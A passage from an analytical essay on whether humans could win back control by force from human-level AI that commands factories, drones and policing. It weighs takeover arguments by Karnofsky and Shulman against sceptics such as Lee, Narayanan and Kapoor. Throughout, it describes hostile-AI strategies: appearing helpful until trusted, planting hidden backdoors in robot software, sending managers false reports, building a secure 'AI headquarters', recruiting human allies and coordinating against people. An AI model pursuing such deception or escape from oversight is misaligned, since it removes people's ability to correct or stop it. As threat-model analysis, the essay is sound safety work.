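# Whether humans could retake control by force from human-level AI that holds robots and weapons

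## Human-level AI in control of factories, weapons and policing

Much writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how people might lose control of AI systems. A further question is whether they could then retake control by force. The opponent considered here is AI that plans about as well as a good military general staff, rather than AI far more intelligent than any human. Its strength lies in its numbers, its speed and the machinery it commands.

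In this scenario, AI systems run automated factories, fleets of drones (uncrewed aircraft steered by a person or by software) and ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fight). They also run the cameras, databases and patrols that police use to watch a population. People no longer decide what all of this is used for, and some take up arms to regain that control.

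Human-level AI means AI that can do the work of capable people, including military planning, about as well as they do, but faster and in many copies. The machine side is the AI systems and everything they command, including people who serve them willingly, for pay or under threat, such as a police officer who takes orders from the AI. The human side is the people trying to regain control and everything they command, including machines that still obey them, such as a drone controlled by a rebel.

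### What the AI has and what it lacks

An AI system is software, so whoever has enough chips can run many copies of it. Training a large system takes far more computation than running it, and the chips that trained it can then run copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each running copy uses 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the United States armed forces. His inputs are rough values adapted from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and he chose them to suit such AI arriving early, around 2036. Her central values would give more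 copies at a later date.

Those copies could do only what a person working remotely from a computer could do. Without machines to control, even a hundred million of them could not hold a bridge. Karnofsky expects people to supply the machines, because AI that runs companies, vehicles, robots and military drones makes money for its owners. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to think that AI capable of office work would need little more to do physical work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.) He points out that industrial arms have surpassed human arms in precision and force for over half a century, and that remote operators have long used machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. AI that could do every remote job would provide the cheap, competent control that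 these machines have lacked.

A fast AI system has a large advantage over a human staff in work that is mostly thinking, and a small one in work that is mostly moving and building. It can read a report, compare plans and issue orders faster, but it cannot make concrete set sooner or get a lorry across a desert in minutes.

The AI in the scenario is not superhuman at strategy. Like capable human commanders, it can misread an enemy, fall for a feint or launch an offensive that fails. It fights with weapons that already exist or that good engineers could build from present knowledge. These limits exclude the best-known accounts of an AI takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which an AI out-plans everybody and invents weapons that no army can counter. An AI with those abilities would win almost by definition, leaving little to examine.

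Karnofsky assumes no superintelligence but still lets the AI systems research advanced weapons, including biological ones, and break into computers across the world. Binder's scenario is closer to the one considered here because it assumes neither superintelligence nor new technology. But he expects the assumption of no new technology to stop holding after the automated economy has doubled a few times, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones. The scenario therefore describes a short war better than a long one.

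In this scenario, the AI systems also act together and intend to keep control. Karnofsky likewise sets aside why AI systems might turn on people, to ask who would win.

### How far this is from the end of 2026

No AI system commands an industrial base at the end of 2026, and of the abilities the scenario requires, AI is stronger at software work than at judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI for an update it published in November, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Commanding an army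 requires a good deal of judgment whose results arrive late and cannot be checked automatically, so AI does not yet meet even the "human-level" part of the premise.

Unsupervised physical work lags further behind. Robots still struggle to fold a sheet, while language models may have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, according to Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026). Most of the robots that have automated manufacturing are fixed machines that repeat one task. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where humanoid robots (robots with arms, hands and usually legs, built for places made for people) need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15. A humanoid that customers in San Francisco can hire to clean their homes is steered remotely by a person and staggers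 on stairs, according to ASCII.jp's *ヒューマノイド派遣サービスに掃除を頼んでみた／AIの「断る力」に危うさ* (2026). More than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Advanced robots are also very likely to fail at anything outside their training data, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports, and a factory under attack would be full of such situations.

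The gap may close quickly. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main conference on robot learning in November, records that Fable 5.2, a general model developed by Anthropic, succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on a test of controlling two robotic arms, a far higher rate than many models built only for robots. The report nevertheless calls general-purpose robotics "still a long way off".

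### What counts as retaking control

Retaking control means regaining the power to decide who runs production, arms and government. People could lack that power even if humanity had not been defeated in Karnofsky's sense, which requires everyone to be dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

Humans could survive without retaking control. A few million people might live on in mountains and forests that the AI has no use for. Or an entire population might live in comfort, with food and housing from automated industry, but have no say in what that industry makes or whom the drones watch.

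In a stalemate, the human side holds some territory, perhaps a province with its own farms and workshops, and neither side can dislodge the other. The people there do more than survive, since they govern themselves. But the machine side controls everywhere else, and if its industry grows faster than the province's, the balance of power shifts in its favor even if the front doesn't move.

Under a negotiated settlement, the AI might keep the factories and leave the cities to elected governments. People could reasonably prefer that to a war, and some settlements would give them back real authority. Whether a settlement amounts to retaking control depends on who could break it. If the AI kept its weapons and the means to make more, people would have their rights only as long as the AI allowed them.

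People would meet the definition if they could redirect, replace or switch off the AI systems and make those decisions last. They would not have to destroy the AI, and could even leave it in charge of every assembly line. Destroying the machine side's industry would meet the definition only if people then governed what was left and could rebuild it.

### Three stages of dependence on people

Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. What an uprising could achieve depends on how much the AI systems still need people.

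In the dependent stage, industry run by AI stops if people stop working. In a drone factory, AI systems plan production, steer the assembly arms and inspect the finished drones, while people load the parts, free jammed machines, drive the lorries and maintain the power station. If the people walk out, the arms keep moving only until the parts run out or the first serious fault occurs. All industry today depends on people at least this much. Cotra observes in another Planned Obsolescence essay that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%, however many tractors or robots it owned.

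The mixed stage begins when industry can keep running without people, but at much lower output. Mobile robots now load parts and make simple repairs, slowly and with many mistakes. After a walkout, the factory still makes drones at perhaps a third of the old rate, and some of its production lines stay idle because no robot can repair them.

By the self-sufficient stage, industry can maintain and expand itself without human work. Robots mine the ore, build the power stations, make the chips and assemble more robots. The drone factory keeps producing after the last people leave, and a year later there is a second factory next to it. Cotra's test of self-sufficiency is whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. This test is stricter than a war requires, because passing it would eventually take new science, while the AI side in a war only has to keep going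 until the fighting ends.

Now suppose that the same uprising breaks out in each stage. Every worker strikes on the same morning, and armed groups begin to destroy 2,000 drones a day out of a stock of 100,000. The factories made 2,400 a day before the strike. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) If r is the number of new drones per day once the strike has begun, the stock after t days is

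100,000 + (r − 2,000) × t.

In the dependent stage, r falls to zero and the drones run out after 50 days. In the mixed stage, output falls to a third, so r is 800 and the stock lasts about 83 days. In the self-sufficient stage, r stays at 2,400 and the stock grows by 400 drones a day, so the rebels could keep fighting equally well for a year without getting closer to victory.

A real uprising would be less orderly. Its fighters would suffer losses and might destroy fewer drones each week. In the dependent stage, the machine side could use stored parts, force strikers back to work or pay others to replace them, and a strike that stopped the factories might also stop the strikers' food deliveries. The machine side could still lose in the self-sufficient stage, since the human side could attack the factories and power stations instead of the drones. Refusing to work can decide the war in the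 dependent stage but has no effect on the machine side once it is self-sufficient.

The two sides may not know which stage they are in. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work, people do odd tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are. Humans who overestimated their importance could risk everything on a strike that failed, while humans who underestimated it could miss their best chance and pass the point of no return, after which nothing they could do would have a real chance of success.

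### What a comparison of forces has to count

The most obvious measure of each side's strength is the number of fighters, drones, ground robots and weapons it can use on the first day. Counting all humans or all AI copies would overstate each side's forces, because most of the world's billions of people have no weapons or training and most copies of an AI system have no body. An extra copy helps with planning, repair schedules or surveillance, but it adds firepower only if it has a machine to steer.

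Replacement rate is the number of new fighters or machines a side can field per day. It matters more the longer a war lasts, because losses use up the initial stock. Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. The human side can recruit and train adults within months, but only from the existing population. Its replacement rate for weapons depends on how many factories it still holds.

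Speed in combat includes both how fast each side moves and how fast it observes, decides and acts, which is called its decision cycle. A side with a faster cycle can strike again before its opponent has reacted to the last strike. How much this helps depends on whether its drones, fuel and ammunition can keep up with its orders.

Another factor is cohesion, the degree to which the parts of a side keep acting together despite losses, fear and offers from the enemy. Well-armed armies have collapsed for lack of it. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on cohesion among the machines, because he assumes that AI systems across the world coordinate, including those that people were trying to use for their own defence. Human cohesion would depend on whether governments, armies and ordinary workers joined the same fight.

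Finally, both sides need supplies to keep going. The machine side needs electricity, chips, spare parts, communications and, until it is self-sufficient, human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk, Cotra proposes asking how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether they must be experts or could simply follow the AI's directions, which is a finer measure than the three stages. A walkout by ten thousand people could do the machine side great harm if they were irreplaceable engineers, but far less if they were labourers following instructions, who might be replaced by the next morning. The human side needs food, water, medicine, fuel and ammunition, some of which come from industry that the machine side runs. The same power grid may supply a data centre and a city's water pumps, so cutting it would hurt both sides, and the outcome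 would depend on which could last longer without it.

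## The case that the machines would win

People who expect the machine side to win think it would lead on nearly all of these measures, even if it planned no better than its opponents. Karnofsky made this argument on Cold Takes in 2022. In 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast how a takeover by robots and military force might go. Most of his account is in the second part of the two-part interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

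Neither man numbers his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. There are enough copies of the AI to rival humanity in skilled labour.
2. The copies control robots, weapons and factories, or can get them.
3. They share the aim of taking power from people, and they act together.
4. They can replace their losses faster than people can inflict them.
5. People do not destroy the AI or shut it down while it is still weak.

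If all five are true, people face an opponent with more skilled minds and more machines, and they have already missed the time when it was easiest to beat.

The scenario assumes many copies of an AI that control factories and weapons and share a common purpose. Anyone who argues that the machines would win still has to show that they could replace their losses, that people could not strike early enough to stop them, that they would have enough copies and robots, and that the copies would keep their common purpose throughout a war.

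### The number of copies

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The comparison leaves out working hours. A copy that ran day and night would work about 8,760 hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 for a full-time employee. At human speed, 300 million copies would therefore do as much work as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

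Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could look for ways to run on fewer. He explained the second method in a 2023 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. If the copies make their own software twice as efficient, twice as many can run on the same chips. If the larger workforce can then double the efficiency again, the population keeps growing without new hardware. He expects experiments and construction to slow parts of this process, but he still thinks AI could outnumber people without becoming more intelligent than they are.

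Holden Karnofsky concludes on Cold Takes that a hostile population with human-like skills, about as large as humanity, is "a civilization-level problem". He compares it to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about AI systems without bodies.

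The comparison is a good reason to worry, but it does not settle who would win. Once every factory, drone squadron and front has a competent planner, another hundred million planners add little unless they can invent new weapons, as the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario can. The machines therefore gain less from their numbers in this scenario than in his.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million people appearing in about 2027 (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and wrote that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's population is smaller than Karnofsky's, but he gives it the knowledge of Nobel Prize winners and superhuman speed. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) argues that conventional military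 frameworks cannot contain artificial general intelligence. Both arguments concern AI that exceeds human ability, so neither shows that human-level AI would win.

### Robots, weapons and human hands

In the first part of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman starts his account of how AI would get its machines with the car industry. He says robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make few of them, and they make few because nobody has good software to control them. Manufacturers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but over 60 million cars. If car factories switched to robots and produced the same total weight, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic is plausible, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots.

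People would build the first of these robots. Shulman imagines an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset, so that an AI system can see the work and tell them which part to pick up and where to fit it. Once there were enough robots, they would do the physical work too, and he thinks their number could then double in less than a year.

This part of his account assumes AI above human level, which manages every step of the conversion with superhuman skill and coaches workers better than any person could. Without that skill, the conversion would more likely resemble his own example of American industry in the Second World War, which took several years to convert to military production. The machine side might still get its robots, but people would have longer to notice and react.

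Shulman thinks governments would give AI weapons because they distrust each other. A country that is a year or two ahead in AI can put off building a robot army that might one day turn on it. As its rivals catch up, its leaders begin to fear defeat more than they fear their own machines, so they order the army built. By then, their automated industry can build it quickly. The takeover may be no more than a government giving an order to its largely automated military and finding that "the order is not obeyed". Even if a country never built such an army, the AI running its factories could start making weapons.

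Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI system access to every robot. Shulman answered that dividing up the access would not help if AI systems had written the robots' software and left hidden weaknesses in all of it. Patel then cited a precedent from Ken Thompson, co-developer of the Unix operating system, who explained in a prize lecture how a programmer could hide a login that nobody else knew about.

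Good control software could also make a small force much stronger. Shulman says that in the opening battles of America's two wars against Iraq, Iraqi losses were about 100 times American losses, largely because American weapons were accurate. The ratio overstates the effect of accuracy alone, because American forces also had better training and control of the air. But accurate weapons don't require superhuman strategy, so this part of his argument also applies to human-level AI.

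### Common purpose and human allies

One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance protects people only if some of the AI systems are on their side. If all the systems have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to work together, the outcome depends on how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. But in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AI systems at different companies to coordinate.

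The machines could also recruit people. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were too few to win by themselves, but their weapons helped them win local battles, and peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied most of the fighters who brought down the empire. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. AI systems could similarly offer advanced technology to governments that had fallen behind in AI, in return for land, workers and protection.

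Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept the deal. Shulman thought some might, because each would fear that a rival would accept if it refused. His scenario also includes threats with new biological weapons and negotiating skill beyond any human politician's, neither of which human-level AI would have. But the basic offer needs only ordinary political skill, and allies would be most valuable to the machines in the dependent stage.

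### Losses the AI can replace

When a soldier dies, an army loses a person who took about two decades to raise and train, but when a drone crashes, the AI system that steered it may still be running in a data centre. Shulman points out that a new chip can run an existing AI system as soon as someone copies the files to it, while every human child has to learn from the beginning. A copy that learned how to evade a new anti-aircraft gun could pass the lesson on to all the others.

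Shulman also doubts that AI systems would fear losing individual copies. Developers constantly create and delete copies during training, so he expects that any goals the systems acquire there would not depend on one copy surviving. If he is right, the machine side could send copies on missions that no human commander could ask of volunteers. It would also be hard to deter by threatening its data centres, as long as some copies survived elsewhere.

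He goes further and imagines AI systems that start a nuclear war because they can rebuild industry from remote sites. But he says that with present technology such sites would have to be very large, since making chips alone takes huge supply chains. An AI limited to present technology would therefore have far more to lose from such a war.

Copying software does not replace lost hardware. If people shoot down 10,000 drones, the machine side still has the software that flew them, but it has to build 10,000 replacements. How fast it can do that depends on how developed its industry is.

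### Whether people could strike early

Shulman does not expect people to recover from a bad start. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had defeated the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but ethical, legal and political limits had stopped them from crushing the insurgents. AI systems might have no such limits, and they could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. He concludes that there is "no John Connor", referring to the hero who leads a human comeback against the machines in the *Terminator* films. He thinks that if people can stop a takeover, they have to do it much earlier.

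Large data centres are few and easy to find, and Shulman says that for an AI attempting a takeover, "the most vulnerable phases are going to be the earliest". He therefore expects a takeover to begin in secret, with AI systems doing good work while people build the chips, robots and factories that the AI would later use against them.

Karnofsky reached much the same view in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. By then he worked at Anthropic, where his wife is president. He said the ideal strategy for a hostile AI would be to "do absolutely nothing" except be helpful until people had put it in charge of almost everything. He thought a biological attack would be one of its worst choices, because it would anger and alert everyone without giving the AI control. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because developers replace their models and the next one might not share its goals.

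If people discovered the plan too soon, they could attack the sites that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky's essay therefore has the AI systems acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might own it on paper, or a government might agree to protect it. The AI systems might also take over a company's servers and send the managers false reports of normal work. From there the systems could buy more property, spread to other sites and build enough weapons to deter an attack, as some small countries do today. People could shut down the AI systems they still controlled, but they would lose the work those systems did.

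Both men admit that much of this could go wrong. Karnofsky calls his appendix on the headquarters "necessarily speculative". Shulman calls the position of AI systems plotting a revolt "astonishingly difficult", because they would have to do well in every test people set them, including planning how to suppress a robot rebellion. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. That estimate allows for the possibility that AI systems never try, so it is not an estimate of their chance of winning a war that has already begun.

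The premise that people miss their chance is only partly true at the start of the war. In the scenario, they have failed to stop the AI before it gained its factories and weapons, but they could still attack while its industry depended on human workers. The AI could no longer hide the large data centres people had built for it.

### Whether warning signs would unite people in time

People might not unite against AI systems in time, even if some of the systems gave themselves away. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing, lying or exploiting security flaws, but he doubts that people would stop using AI because of them. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which would-be rebels mostly avoid small attacks that are bound to fail, then go to war quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. A government watching for a steady rise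 in violence might see very little before the revolt began.

A commenter on a repost of the essay objected that people could switch to fighting just as quickly. The commenter also thought that because an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, people would have more reason to unite than the parties to a civil war, who have many competing interests. But the commenter did not consider this a strong objection, because humanity has an imperfect record of cooperating on global problems.

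The reply is right that if rebels can mobilise within days, as in Karnofsky's comparison, so can the people whom the AI means to overthrow. But a common interest in stopping AI does not give any one country a reason to act first. A government that switched off its AI systems while its rivals kept theirs would lose much of its industry and some of its defences, so its leaders might prefer to wait for more evidence.

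That evidence might be hard to get. Karnofsky warned in 2025 that even an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could go unrecognised as one. Many customers use AI under agreements that require deleting every record of what it did, so investigators might find only the login of the employee it had been working for, and blame the employee. He says keeping the records would be technically easy, and that companies delete them for privacy and business reasons. Better rules on records would make an early human response more likely.

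Nobody would need those records once AI systems openly refused orders. People would then have a clear common enemy, but they would have to organise over phone networks that the systems could monitor or switch off.

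## The case that people could win

Few sceptics of an AI takeover claim that humanity would win a war against AI. Most argue that AI would never get the means to fight one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take that position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who runs a newsletter on AI, comes closer to the fight itself in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Neither work sets out a full case for human victory, but such a case needs roughly these premises:

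1. People start with nearly all the world's territory, weapons and skilled labour.
2. The machines run on fixed, visible sites that use a great deal of power.
3. People can out-plan AI that is no better at strategy than they are.
4. Billions of people spread across the world are hard to subdue.
5. States hold nuclear weapons.

These premises fit the present, or the first days of a revolt, better than a world in which AI already runs automated factories, drones and policing. The case that people could win depends on how far the premises would still hold in that world.

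### Who starts with the resources

Lee was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence and that nobody can reliably choose its goals, but he doubts that it would become powerful enough to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare the contest to chess, which computers have long played better than any human. Lee replies that chess players begin with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power.

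Lee's main example comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were of little use until a government had enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman therefore kept control of the war effort, although Lee thinks they were less intelligent than the scientists who worked for them.

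The example is weaker than it looks, because these scientists wanted the Allies to win and never tried to take over. It also supports the opposing case, since if resources matter more than intelligence, whoever holds the factories has the advantage, and in this scenario that is largely the AI. Lee gives good reason to think that a clever program with no property would struggle to start a war, but not that people would beat one that was already well supplied.

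*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, answers him by arguing that AI far better than people in only one or two respects might still have a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who turned a modest lead into dominance. The claim is relevant even without superintelligence, because human-level AI would be far ahead of people in speed and in its ability to copy itself. But the Spaniards needed local allies to do most of the fighting, as Shulman pointed out, so their lead alone did not win the war.

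People would keep some of their original advantage, because automated industry is not the whole economy and the AI would not control every army. But some of the weapons they still held might be useless. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?*, a commentary on American plans for uncrewed forces, raises the question of what soldiers would fight with after an enemy had destroyed their robots. The armed services are unlikely to pay for a second set of older, unconnected weapons. An army that had bought mostly autonomous weapons could lose them without a battle if the AI stopped obeying. People's supply of usable weapons would therefore depend on what their governments had bought years earlier.

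The same commentary rests on the view that "war is a human endeavor", meaning that people fight wars for human ends and weapons are only the means. That is a sensible warning to generals who expect software to win wars for them, but they can't use it to predict what a nonhuman enemy with its own ends would do.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change the world over decades and to remain a tool that people control. Much of their argument depends on separating an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, an AI system could be very capable and still have little power if nobody gave it money,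 machines or authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. More capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, concentrates on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They would give each system only the access it needs for its task, monitor it, and build in switches that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

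Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it make important decisions. Karnofsky and Shulman fear that a deceptive system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect deception.

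All of these defences have failed by the time the war in the scenario begins. The essay mainly argues that such a war will not happen, and it leaves out military AI on the grounds that the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. It is therefore poor evidence about who would win.

The distinction between capability and power is still useful for planning the war, because people could reduce the AI's power without destroying any of its copies. They could do this by cutting the connections between the copies and the machines they steer.

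Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the machines could not talk large numbers of people into betraying their own side. They could still pay or threaten people, which is how human occupiers have usually found collaborators.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", a definition from the scholars Marchant and Stevens. A resilient society spreads its defences widely, so that one failure does not bring down everything. This means better protection for infrastructure, early warning of attacks, and wide access to AI for defenders. They acknowledge that some of these measures, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

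Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), uses the early internet as a precedent. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster, and paying people who reported security flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

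The precedent is hard to apply to a war. Those software makers could work in safety, but AI that ran the police could arrest the repair crews. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that attackers do not have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects. They say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the kind of coordination that resilience requires.

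Preparations made before the takeover would mostly help people hold out. A town with its own wells, generators and food stores could survive for months after the AI cut off its supplies. But holding out would help people retake control only if the AI's side grew weaker in the meantime.

### Planning against an equal

Lee thinks even a superintelligent AI would often be wrong about war. Chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, but generals know little about the enemy's position and plans. Lee thinks battles may be too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent. Better planners can think of better things to try, but they still need time and resources to try them. As *The Power of Intelligence* points out, any limit on a superintelligence also applies to a less intelligent system. If Lee is right, human-level AI would make mistakes that people could exploit.

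He adds that people could get advice from AI too. A chess player who copies a program's moves has about an even chance against an opponent using the same program. Lee expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, and he thinks people could retrain copies of a rogue system to help defend them. In the scenario, people would need chips to run those copies and a way to be sure the copies were loyal.

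Even if both sides planned equally well, the side with larger reserves would be more likely to win. As an invented example, suppose that each battle is a coin toss, and that the human side loses the war after three defeats, while the machine side, with its larger reserves, loses after six. The war would last at most eight battles, and people would have to win six before losing three. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of eight results, 37 contain at least six human victories, so people would win the war about 14% of the time. To have an even chance of winning the war, they would need about a 68% chance of winning each battle.

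People can out-plan human-level AI on a given day, but they would have to keep doing it if the machines could better withstand defeats. The stronger side's reserves help it in every battle, even those where surprise or error favors the weaker side.

Speed could upset this balance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but they think speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can leave the fast parts to narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole. A self-aiming anti-aircraft gun is one such tool. It is less clear whether these tools would be enough against an enemy that also planned and gave orders faster.

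### Slow work at fixed sites

Much of Lee's scepticism comes from his reporting on robots. In his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, he recalls seeing delivery robots at George Mason University six years earlier. The wheeled boxes carried lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but that still hasn't happened. He suspects that making the robots reliable, paying people to maintain them and earning a profit all took longer than expected. He thinks robots that can replace people are decades away.

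Narayanan and Kapoor find the same delay in the history of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric power did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. One critic thinks they understate AI's impact but agrees, in *AI is not normal technology*, that AI adoption is slow.

Some of these delays would disappear in a war, because the machine side would not need to make a profit, satisfy a safety regulator or persuade a cautious customer. One participant in a discussion on Understanding AI argued that AI with millions of copies could also pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. But motors would still wear out and prototypes would still fail, which would limit how fast the machine side could expand and repair the factories it already has in the scenario. The human side would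 face much the same delays in rebuilding its industry.

The argument from fixed sites is stronger. Data centres and power stations would be no easier to hide under AI control, and the AI would have to supply and defend every new factory. A reader of Lee's review asked whether a hostile AI could manage with existing energy supplies, or would have to spend a decade getting permission for another 100 gigawatts. An AI that ran the police would be unlikely to wait for permission, but it would still have to build the power stations. People would know which sites to attack, but they might not be able to get past the drones and guns defending them.

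### Many people and nuclear weapons

A large, scattered human population would be a serious problem for the AI while it still depended on human workers, because it would have to let people into its plants without being sure which of them would damage the equipment. Once it was self-sufficient, it could keep everyone out and leave distant populations alone. People would be as numerous and scattered as before, which would help them survive, but to retake control they would have to come together and attack the places the machines defended best.

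The AI has no nuclear weapons in this scenario. States could still use theirs as long as their leaders could reach the crews and the weapons still worked. This would not guarantee victory, because a nuclear attack on the machines could also destroy much of what people were fighting to regain.

### Where the two cases part

The case for the machines and the case for people give different answers to eight questions:

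1. How fast could the machine side build more robots and weapons? Shulman expects a much quicker build-up than Lee does.
2. How long would its industry need human workers, and how many?
3. Could people destroy machines faster than factories replaced them? The war in Ukraine gives some evidence on how automated forces perform and how quickly they wear down.
4. Would faster decisions win battles, or would the pace depend on fuel, ammunition and movement?
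5. Which side would suffer more from damage to its power supply, communications and software?
6. Could people use nuclear weapons against the machines without ruining themselves?
7. Could the machine side hold down a hostile population, and would it need to?
8. Which governments, soldiers and AI systems would fight on each side?

The timing of a human attack also matters, because the answers could change as the machine side grew. Its advantage in force might eventually become too large to overcome.

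## How fast a machine force could be built

How quickly the machine side could add to its forces depends partly on how many robots exist when the war begins. Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). Other research firms counted more. Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and IDC counted about 18,000 robots, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Shulman imagined converted car factories producing a billion robots a year, more than 50,000 times the highest of these counts.

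Humanoid robot shipments then more than tripled, from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the same six months of 2026. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 from July to September, which brings its nine-month total above 38,000.

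Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as a humanoid. AGIBOT, the largest seller, includes wheeled models, and its rival Unitree objects to this (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). But wheeled models can't explain the whole gap, because the two research firms' sales figures for Unitree, which mainly sells legged robots, also differ by more than 1,000.

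The market research firms disagree more sharply about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global classed over 70% of first-half shipments as industrial or commercial. Counterpoint found that 13% went to manufacturing, 5% to warehouses and logistics, about 19% to serving and guiding the public, and most of the rest to entertainment, data collection and research. Much of this difference probably comes from the labels, since a robot that greets customers in a shop is commercial but does no industrial work. IDC (2026) is closer to Counterpoint, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. By Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, and many of those were in trials.

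Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous than humanoids. Factories had 5 million in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 59% of those new robots, and Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted. Whichever side controlled China's factories would therefore have most of the world's capacity to make robots.

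### Forecasts of robot production

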